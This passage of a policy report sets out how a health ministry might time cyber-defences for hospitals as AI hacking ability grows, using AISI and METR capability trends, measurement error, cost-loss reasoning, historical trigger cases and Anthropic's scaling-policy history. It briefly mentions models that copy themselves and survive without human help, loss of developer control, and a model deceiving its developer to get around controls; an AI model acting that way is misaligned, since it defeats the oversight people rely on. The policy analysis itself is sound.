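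Models have already passed the trigger for device replacement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from September 2025, could complete 16-minute hacking tasks four times out of five. Better defences in the meantime would add little time, since raising the limit from 20 hours to 40 gains only five months. For the trigger to be at today's level of 5 hours, the other defences would have to hold until models could complete an intrusion that takes an expert 735 hours, or about 18 weeks of full-time work.

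So the ministry has to decide about the devices now. If it starts today, it will finish 26 months after models reach the 20-hour level. It should begin with the devices easiest for intruders to reach, and rely on emergency patching and filtering to protect the rest.

### How fast AI task length doubles

Most estimates of d use a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, an exponential curve fitted the growth in time horizons much better than a straight line, and METR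 has seen no sign of the growth levelling off.

AISI applies the method to hacking tasks, with a stricter standard of 80 per cent success and a cap on how much text a model may process per task. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024.

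| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Trigger value for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's data since late 2024, calculated by AISI | Software | 4.2 months | 7.4 hours |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 11.9 hours |
| AISI, February 2026, for the period since late 2024 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 8.3 hours |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 13.1 hours |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 9.6 hours |

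The ministry's doubling time of 5 months is a round figure in the middle of the three recent estimates. It may be too long. In May 2026 AISI could not yet tell whether the two models that had beaten its trend, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, marked the start of a faster one. Judging by the title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks progress since then has been large. The estimates also describe the best models, which are mostly closed. If open-weight models are catching up, their capabilities must be doubling faster.

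The tests are also running out of hard tasks. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. An early trigger has a practical advantage because a test suite like AISI's can still measure 8.7 hours but has no 20-hour tasks.

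Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling, which supports using the formula for emergency patching and filtering. The 8-minute trigger for device replacement falls in the easier range, so even a planner who noticed when AI reached it would probably have had less than 36 months.

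### When progress speeds up or jumps

A trigger value is right only for the doubling time that planners assumed when they set it. METR has examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

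If hacking ability in open-weight models sped up by the same factor, d would fall from 5 months to 2.5. The models would then reach the 20-hour level three months after a reading of 8.7 hours instead of six, and filtering would be three months late. The ministry should therefore recalculate its triggers whenever the estimate of d changes. Until then, it can use a value of d near the low end of the estimates. With d at 4 months, for example, the trigger for filtering is 7.1 hours.

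Progress also comes in jumps, because a model's ability becomes visible only when someone tests it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours on software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too conservative.

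If open-weight models made the same jump in hacking, the ministry's readings would go from 5 hours to 12, with none near its 8.7-hour trigger. At 12 hours, less than four months would remain before the 20-hour level, but filtering takes six months.

Closed models can give earlier notice of such a jump. If they reach each level G months before open-weight models do, the ministry can set a trigger on the best closed model at

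trigger value = x* × 2^(−(L−G)/d)

The AI Security Institute put this lead at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. If G is 4 months, the trigger for filtering is 15.2 hours on the best closed model. The trigger for emergency patching is 23 hours, which is above x* because patching takes less time to set up than open-weight models take to catch up. The trigger for device replacement is still only 14 minutes.

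The ministry should act on whichever trigger comes first. Both kinds of model would reach their triggers on the same day if they improved smoothly, but one may jump before the other. The ministry should also use the low end of the range for G, because if it assumed a lead of 7 months and the true lead was 4, the trigger for closed models would come 3 months late.

### Allowing for measurement error

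Suppose the error in the ministry's test has a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two thirds of readings are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When a model's true level is 8.7 hours, a reading is as likely to be too low as too high. A trigger set at exactly 8.7 hours would therefore give a late alarm half the time.

To bring that chance down to about 10 per cent, the ministry has to lower the trigger by 1.28 standard deviations, since a normally distributed error falls further below zero than that only one time in ten. This gives

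trigger value = 8.7 × 2^(−1.28 × 0.5) = 5.6 hours

The drawback is that the ministry will usually start about three months earlier than it needs to, and sometimes much earlier. The following table shows the trade-off for a single test. An alarm at a true level of 4 hours would be nearly six months too early.

| Trigger value for filtering | Chance of no alarm at a true level of 8.7 hours | Chance of an alarm at a true level of 4 hours |
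|---|---|---|
| 8.7 hours | 50% | 1% |
| 7 hours | 26% | 5% |
| 5.6 hours | 10% | 17% |
| 4 hours | 1% | 50% |

Real errors can be larger than half a doubling. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. With an error that large, the same 10 per cent rule would put the trigger at 3.9 hours.

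Better testing makes a later trigger safe. Averaging four independent tests would halve the error and allow a trigger of 7 hours. Extra attempts are cheap, as AISI paid about $85 for a full run of Opus 4.6 on a simulated network. But repeating the test on one network doesn't remove the error caused by that network's peculiarities, so the ministry would need several networks, each built by experts.

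Averaging can't remove an error that all the tests share, such as a wrong estimate of how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the reanalysis could not test what happens if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

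A 10 per cent error in d matters little, since it moves the filtering trigger to between 7.9 and 9.4 hours. But if the reading is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the timing is off by six months, which is the whole lead time for filtering. The ministry can avoid much of this error by having the same experts time the intrusions used for the test and for the 20-hour limit. If those experts are slow, both numbers will be too high by about the same factor, and the comparison will still be sound.

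### How likely the threat has to be

The 10 per cent chance of a late alarm was an arbitrary choice. The ministry can replace it with a figure based on what the measure costs and what it would save.

Suppose filtering costs $60 million and would avoid $400 million in losses if models reached the 20-hour level before the hospitals were otherwise ready. If the chance of that is p, waiting has an expected loss of p × 400, while acting costs 60 whatever happens. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

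p > cost ÷ avoidable loss = 60 ÷ 400 = 15%

This is known as the cost-loss rule. It counts only losses that the measure would prevent, so the 400 excludes damage that filtering can't stop. A ministry that particularly wants to avoid the worst outcomes, such as patients dying in an outage, can give them more weight, which lowers the threshold.

Preparation needs much less certainty. Suppose the preparatory actions for filtering, the standby contract and the traffic records, cost $2 million, and that without them filtering would come too late. If the threat arrives, the ministry will still have to pay $60 million for filtering itself, so preparing makes it better off by 400 − 60, or $340 million. Preparation is worthwhile when

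p > 2 ÷ (400 − 60) = 0.6%

This threshold is 25 times lower than the one for filtering. It assumes that the ministry will later recognise when to buy. If the ministry would do so only half the time, the threshold rises to 1.2 per cent, which is still very low.

The ministry can turn these percentages into readings. If the test is its only evidence, and the error is half a doubling, today's reading of 5 hours means there is about a 5.5 per cent chance that the model's true level has already reached 8.7 hours, with the 20-hour level less than six months away. That chance is too low to justify buying filtering, which would cost $60 million and save an expected $22 million, but it is easily high enough to justify preparation, which would cost $2 million and bring an expected benefit of nearly $19 million. The ministry should sign the standby contract now and buy filtering when the reading reaches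 6.1 hours, where the chance is 15 per cent.

Preparing first also lets the ministry buy later. If the contract and the traffic records cut the remaining lead time from six months to three, the 15 per cent threshold corresponds to a reading of 9.2 hours rather than 6.1. At the assumed pace, this gives the ministry three more months to gather evidence before it spends $60 million.

A shorter lead time is also the best protection against a wrong estimate of d. If progress suddenly becomes twice as fast, an unprepared ministry that acts at 6.1 hours will have about 4.3 months to do a six-month job. A prepared ministry that acts at 9.2 hours will have 2.8 months to do a three-month job, so it will finish about a week late.

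For these reasons a plan usually needs two triggers for each expensive measure, an early one for preparation and a later one for the measure itself. The early trigger will produce more false alarms, but each costs $2 million instead of $60 million. This works less well if preparations expire. If the standby contract cost $2 million every year and the threat took ten years to arrive, the ministry would have spent $20 million before the threat arrived.

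### Testing triggers on a Dutch dam

Planners can check beforehand whether any trigger value would work. Dutch researchers did this in 2019 with a computer model of the Afsluitdijk, a dam between the Wadden Sea and Lake IJssel. Around 2050, planners expect to decide whether to change the renovated dam. If its yearly chance of failure had risen to 1 in 5,000, they would raise the dam. If the chance had fallen to 1 in 12,000, they could remove part of the outer structure to make more room for nature.

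For each possible trigger value, the researchers calculated two probabilities: that planners would act when nothing had changed, and that they would fail to act when the dam had reached its tipping point. They multiplied each probability by the cost of that mistake. A low trigger wastes money on unnecessary work and a high one allows more flood damage, so the best trigger has the lowest total of these expected costs.

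The first signpost tested was the average rate of sea-level rise. It detected faster sea-level rise almost without error but gave almost no sign of stronger storms, which could endanger the dam just as much. The long-term average of each year's highest water level worked for both dangers, and the total cost was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres.

For the nature option, no trigger value on that signpost kept both kinds of mistake rare, probably because a failure chance of 1 in 12,000 is hard to distinguish from the legal standard of 1 in 10,000. Adding measurements from four neighbouring stations helped. But the calculation treated the stations as independent, and one storm can raise the water at all of them.

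When no trigger value works, the researchers recommend looking for a better signpost or choosing measures that do not depend on one. They also regard the choice of trigger as partly political, because false alarms and late alarms burden different groups. In the hospital example, the ministry pays for a false alarm and patients suffer from a late one.

### The alert system in Austin

The Afsluitdijk study was a simulation, but in May 2020 Austin, Texas, began using calculated triggers against COVID-19, a real threat that could grow exponentially. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed the system for an area of about 2.2 million people.

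The city tracked the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions, because case counts depended too much on how many people got tested and deaths came weeks after infection. The strictest of the four stages of restrictions, red, was an order to stay at home.

To set the triggers, Yang and colleagues simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times. They looked for the values that minimised the cost of restrictions while giving at least a 95 per cent chance that intensive care would not run out of beds. They assumed that each stage cost ten times as much per day as the one below it. The best triggers were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. They then tested these and four alternatives on 300 new simulations.

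| Rule | Median days in the red stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, triggers of 10, 20 and 120 admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Only two stages, trigger of 90 admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, designed to protect total hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| French thresholds, based on intensive care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard thresholds, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

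Removing the intermediate stages more than quadrupled the time under a stay-at-home order. The French thresholds did worse than Austin's on both counts, probably because intensive care beds fill some time after admissions start to rise. The comparison favours Austin's triggers, since the researchers used the same model to design them and to compare the rules. Still, it shows how much harm an untested trigger can do even when it looks reasonable.

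In October 2020, Austin's hospitals reduced their estimate of the intensive care beds available for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. This moved the tipping point, so the researchers recalculated the triggers and found that the orange and red stages should start earlier. They checked the model every week and found no other need to change the triggers. To keep the public's trust, the city waited until admissions were rising again to announce the new triggers, but left enough time to explain them.

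Austin entered the red stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. By March 2021 the county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas. We can't attribute the whole difference to the triggers, because places also differed in age, health and how carefully people behaved.

The city had two advantages over the hospital ministry. Its restrictions slowed the virus, whereas filtering protects hospitals without slowing AI progress. The city could also lift its restrictions when admissions fell, which it did in February and March. Even so, it had almost no margin. If it had kept the triggers designed for 331 beds, it would probably have entered the red stage later and run out of room in intensive care.

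## Making sure a trigger is acted on

The health ministry now knows at which test reading it should buy provider-level filtering. That won't protect any hospital if nobody looks at the results in August, or if the finance ministry takes half a year to release the $60 million. Before the reading arrives, the ministry needs six other things:

- *A named watcher*: one official runs the tests and has to report each result within a week, whatever it is.
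- *A named decider*: one person, with a deputy for holidays, has to respond to the report by a fixed date.
- *Legal authority*: the decider can order internet providers to block traffic, including at private hospitals.
- *Money already set aside*: the $60 million sits in a reserve that needs no further approval.
- *A rehearsed action*: a few hospitals have tried the filters and know which devices stop working.
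- *A rule for revising the trigger*: everyone knows who may change the number and on what evidence, and that they must publish their reasons.

A gap in this list usually lengthens the lead time, and the health ministry can calculate how far that lowers the trigger value. Suppose preparation has cut the lead time for filtering to three months, which puts the trigger value at 13.2 hours before any allowance for measurement error. If the finance ministry then needs four months to approve the money, the lead time becomes seven months and the trigger value falls to 7.6 hours. The health ministry would have to commit itself four months earlier, on weaker evidence, to allow for the approval time.

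### Authority and money on the Thames

The Thames plan had fixed heights, indicators and review dates, but its advisers thought it still lacked legal force and secure funding. The advisory group includes the heads of the Port of London Authority and the flood reinsurer Flood Re. It made four requests in a letter to Thérèse Coffey, then environment secretary, about the ten-year review and the updated plan, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*.

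The group wanted the plan to have statutory status in spatial planning, the system that decides what people may build and where. It said a long-term funding solution was essential, and it asked the government to review how to maintain and pay for the many defences that third parties own. It also wanted councils and the Environment Agency to have lasting resources to keep the public informed and involved. An adaptive plan depends on this more than most plans do, because the reasons for keeping riverside land empty have to be explained to the public for decades.

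The advisers were still asking for these things about a decade after the government approved the plan. The Dutch settled authority and money by law near the start. It is too early to tell whether this difference will delay a wall in London.

### The vaccine contracts of 2009

Authority, money and a ready contract aren't enough if the trigger measures the wrong thing. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics that measured how far a new virus had spread but not how ill it made people. Phase 6, the highest, meant sustained outbreaks in at least two of WHO's regions. WHO declared phase 6 for the new H1N1 strain, known as swine flu, on 11 June 2009, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths.

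Several governments had signed standby contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect at phase 6. Britain's covered up to 132 million doses, enough to vaccinate everyone in the country twice. But most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and most of those vaccinated needed only one dose. Britain's contract with Baxter had a break clause, but its contract with the other manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, did not, so it had to negotiate to cancel part of the order. An official review led by Deirdre Hine counted 457 British deaths, compared with 65,000 in the government's worst case that July. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population.

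The planners had a reason to use spread as the trigger. In June nobody knew how deadly the virus was, and a government that waited for good data on severity would have received its vaccine after the autumn wave. Even with the contracts in place, Britain started vaccinating only on 21 October, close to the peak of that wave.

So acting early was sensible, but governments had tied a very large order to one early signal, and some couldn't easily reduce the order afterwards. A contract that started production at phase 6 and let the buyer settle the quantity two months later would have kept the head start and avoided much of the waste. In 2011, WHO's review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity. In 2013, WHO cut the number of phases to four and separated them from decisions about what each country should do.

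The hospitals' signpost measures AI ability, not damage, so the filtering contract should have a break clause.

### Money released on a forecast

Humanitarian agencies have had better results with prearranged triggers. Relief money often arrives late because agencies appeal for it only once people are in need. Under *forecast-based finance*, an agency and a fund agree beforehand on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a budget, and the fund pays as soon as a forecast crosses the threshold. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies has run such a fund since 2018.

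The United Nations used the approach on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in July 2020. Agencies began preparing when a ten-day forecast showed severe flooding, and a five-day forecast then triggered the release of $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent about 23,000 households 4,500 taka each (roughly $53). Ashley Pople and other economists later compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. The recipients were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood.

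The World Bank's pandemic insurance did much worse with far more money, because its trigger was a count of deaths. The insurance would pay for Ebola only after at least 20 people had died in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but very few across the border, so the insurance never paid out. A death count suits investors because it is hard to dispute, but it comes late and is a poor measure of how much help a country needs.

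Bangladesh also had two advantages that the health ministry lacks. Forecasters could check the trigger against years of river records, whereas the hospital test has no track record. A false alarm would still have given cash to poor families, while unnecessary filters only obstruct hospital traffic.

### Binding oneself or staying free to learn

In Bangladesh, the forecast triggered the release of the money without a fresh debate. Other triggers only require a named person to decide by a deadline and explain the decision. Choosing between the two kinds is difficult because planners want to bind later officials, who will face the actual bill and have every reason to find fault with the test. But planners also want those officials to be able to use what they have learned since.

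Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, mostly favours learning over rigid commitment. Karnofsky helped to develop if-then commitments and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, so the essay is partly a defence of that work. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder if the people who made it foresaw the situation correctly, but otherwise makes the right action harder, and staff may satisfy the letter of a rule that they think is pointless. Burdensome rules that achieve little can also turn people against safety measures in general.

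For the hospitals, the cost of a false alarm is a reasonable guide to whether a response should be automatic. Signing the $2 million standby contract can be automatic, but the $60 million filters should require a decision, provided that the deadline is short. Two weeks of deliberation would lower the trigger value only from 13.2 hours to 12.3. The ministry could also keep inattention from causing a delay by letting the filters go ahead after two weeks unless the minister publishes reasons for stopping them.

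Anthropic has already replaced one automatic trigger with a forced review. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not call for the stricter safeguards. That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company relaxed its own rule because it learned something or because it was unwilling to follow it.

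### If-then commitments in practice

Anthropic's policy is the oldest of the published if-then commitments. Karnofsky's 2024 paper explains such commitments with the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A company with such a model could offer it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that couldn't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

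People who disagree about whether or when a capability will arrive can agree on such a commitment. If the capability arrives soon, as some expect, so will the protections, while people who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. The commitment also gives a company's security staff something to plan towards.

By September 2024 three companies had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 had promised to have one by early 2025. OpenAI would deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model it rated "critical". Anthropic attached sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds, and committed to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but would decide case by case which protections each required.

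In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short of even these modest promises in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of this had created much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin, because nobody could yet calculate one with confidence.

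A more serious case came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required stricter safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one that Anthropic could not show to be far enough below it. The second condition applied because the tests gave no clear answer.

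Anthropic could act quickly because it had started early. When it released its previous model, it had already warned that the next ones might need stronger protection. The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, and the aim is that copying a very large model would eventually take a thief so long that security staff would notice.

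Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It is therefore unclear whether the activation was a false alarm, but the company considered the cost reasonable. The trigger worked roughly as planned, with an affordable action already prepared and a rule for what to do in case of doubt.

Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, without something like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal with a named officer behind it got them to cooperate. Karnofsky is less sure that the work deserved so much of the company's energy. A focus on a few measures against model theft may also have drawn effort away from small, unglamorous improvements that protect against many kinds of attack.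 A trigger for a tailored defence can weaken generic defences if both compete for the same staff.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, before it had reached the higher levels. The old version implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3 dropped that promise and kept the existing ASL-3 protections. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

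Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the evidence about biological risk was ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after stronger models were out. Second, government action was slow, and politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had described the strongest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

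If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which would have hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, but did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. In the hospital plan, the official who reads the test could face the same pressure if they also had to find the $60 million. Whoever watches for the trigger should therefore work for someone who doesn't pay for the response.

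Critics objected to the loss of the promise. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports a warning from Chris Painter of METR about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits accepts a little more risk each time. A year earlier, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had complained that the company dropped a commitment to define its ASL-4 standards by the time it reached ASL-3, without noting this in its main version history. Anthropic replied that its published documents showed the changes and that it still defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

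In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the policy and ended with a more positive one. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that admits to such risks and still justifies the release would alarm people less than a pause. Other companies, 11 of which have adopted similar frameworks, might also weaken their own promises without becoming more open. But Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because an escape clause let it lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it won't fulfil.

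That argument is partly persuasive, but it means the old trigger was weaker than many people believed. Anthropic acted on the trigger whose consequences it could bear and rewrote the other, which demanded too much. Planners can check for this weakness in advance by asking whether the person who signs a commitment would carry it out when the trigger is reached.

The new version keeps some conditional promises. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It can also pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic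 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

This shows that a company can slow down a release without a fixed threshold, at least for six weeks. But outsiders can't predict such a delay or plan around it, because its length depends on whether Amodei is satisfied. Amodei also wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles he proposes, including outside evaluators working inside AI companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A legal limit would bind every company it covered, which would ease the fear of falling behind that Anthropic cites for dropping its own promise.

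### Defences that belong to others

All these triggers bind companies that develop AI. A developer can add classifiers to its model, but it can't replace a hospital's old scanners or stockpile masks, and its policy doesn't oblige hospitals to do anything when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also prompt governments and other companies to act, but concedes that this mostly didn't happen.

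Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and explains it mainly by incentives. Everyone benefits a little from a society that withstands shocks, while the organisations that slow down or pay for standby capacity bear most of the cost. Companies also like to stay vague about what they would do, because this leaves them room to bargain with regulators. A badly chosen trigger is also embarrassing, since it can raise false alarms that damage credibility or miss real threats and let harm build up.

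Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know where the threshold lies, or how bad crossing it would be, cooperation collapses because each player expects the others to hold back. This happens even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests suggests that AI planners face the same uncertainty about thresholds.

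Under Mengesha's proposed registry of if-then plans, organisations could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their declared trigger was met. Good plans could earn them government contracts or access to public computing. An independent panel would choose the scenarios that the plans must cover.

The registry is a tentative proposal that nobody has tried, and the bonds could backfire. A hospital company that stands to lose money when its trigger is met has a reason to choose a trigger that will rarely be met, or to dispute the reading. Karnofsky describes a similar pressure at Anthropic. Bonds would work better if an outside body took the readings and checked the trigger values. The public plans might be useful even without bonds, because an internet provider that learned from the registry that 200 hospitals would request filtering in the same month could hire staff to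 handle the requests.

### When an incident should alert other countries

Some AI incidents may need a response from several governments. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight criteria for deciding which ones do. The criteria include whether AI helped to cause the incident, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. Each incident falls into one of three groups: escalate (countries must coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer support) or discard (no international response).

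Three kinds of incident trigger immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over its model, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The precedent is the International Health Regulations, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five, including a cyber-espionage campaign by a state-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude. Two of the five led to an alert, including one in which researchers had found an exposed database with 1.5 million login tokens for an AI agent platform. The team discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

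The test covered only ten incidents, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Two of the five escalated cases, a flood of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, didn't reach the required severity in any single category of harm. The team escalated them by judging many small harms together. That was probably right, but another team with the same criteria might have decided differently.

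### Which legal reports could feed a trigger

A trigger needs a steady supply of data, and several laws now require organisations to report incidents. Gomez and colleagues found that the AI laws mostly require reports too late to be much use as warnings. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Nearly every category of serious incident in the European Union's AI Act likewise covers only events that cause harm. One exception to the harm requirement in SB 53 is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

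The best reporting duties for the hospitals come from outside AI law.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Use for the hospital plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Critical safety incidents, mostly after harm | Weak as an early warning |
| AI Act (EU) | AI providers | Serious incidents, nearly always after harm | Weak as an early warning |
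| DORA (EU) | Banks and other financial firms | Computer incidents above measured limits | A model for the ministry's own rules |
| NIS2 (EU) | Essential services, including many hospitals | Incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption | Strong |

The scope of incident reporting laws is a bigger problem than their speed. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York from January 2027. Either deadline is short enough for a defence that takes three months to set up. But California's SB 53 sets very high thresholds, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Long outages at 11 hospitals would make the ministry miss its objective and could still fall below both. The quarterly risk reports that SB 53 requires from developers, mentioned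 by Williams and Freund, may be more useful because a developer can assess a risk before anyone is harmed.

DORA, the EU's rules for the computer systems of financial firms, has more practical thresholds. They include an outage of more than 24 hours and an incident affecting more than 100,000 clients. Firms must also group incidents with the same root cause. The same rule would help the ministry's analysts count campaigns rather than single attacks.

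Some harms occur continuously rather than as single incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be met, so Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual change in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. The hospitals' alarm, which goes off at 13 serious attempts a quarter, already works this way.

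Developers will often see a new danger first, because it shows up in their own tests and in what people ask their models to do. They also have the least incentive to report it, as Gomez and colleagues point out. A duty on hospitals can't fix that, so the ministry also needs to require developers to tell whoever runs the hospital plan when a model passes a stated test, before the release and whether or not anyone has come to harm.

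## How much warning AI-enabled cyberattack gave in 2025 and 2026

Even a prompt report from an AI developer helps hospitals only if they have time to act on it. In April 2026 an American company announced a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and about 20 weeks later anyone could download a Chinese model that did this almost as well. Defenders are likely to have about that much time to prepare.

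### Toner's argument for a buffer

In 2025 Toner argued that governments should not expect to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists permanently. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the strongest models of the day, because these need huge computing clusters, which are few enough to monitor. But hacking a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and once one model reaches that level, later models need less computing power to match it. A government trying to restrict that capability would have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil naturally contains a little.

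Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer to build defences. For cyberattack, that could mean teaching infrastructure operators what to expect, putting the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can make it end later by delaying wide access, for instance by keeping the newest models private for some months. They can also make it start earlier by forecasting specific capabilities better, as companies do when they test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough, since AI may advance too quickly, infrastructure operators may prove too hard to change, or a new technique may suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking.

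### How far behind open-weight models are

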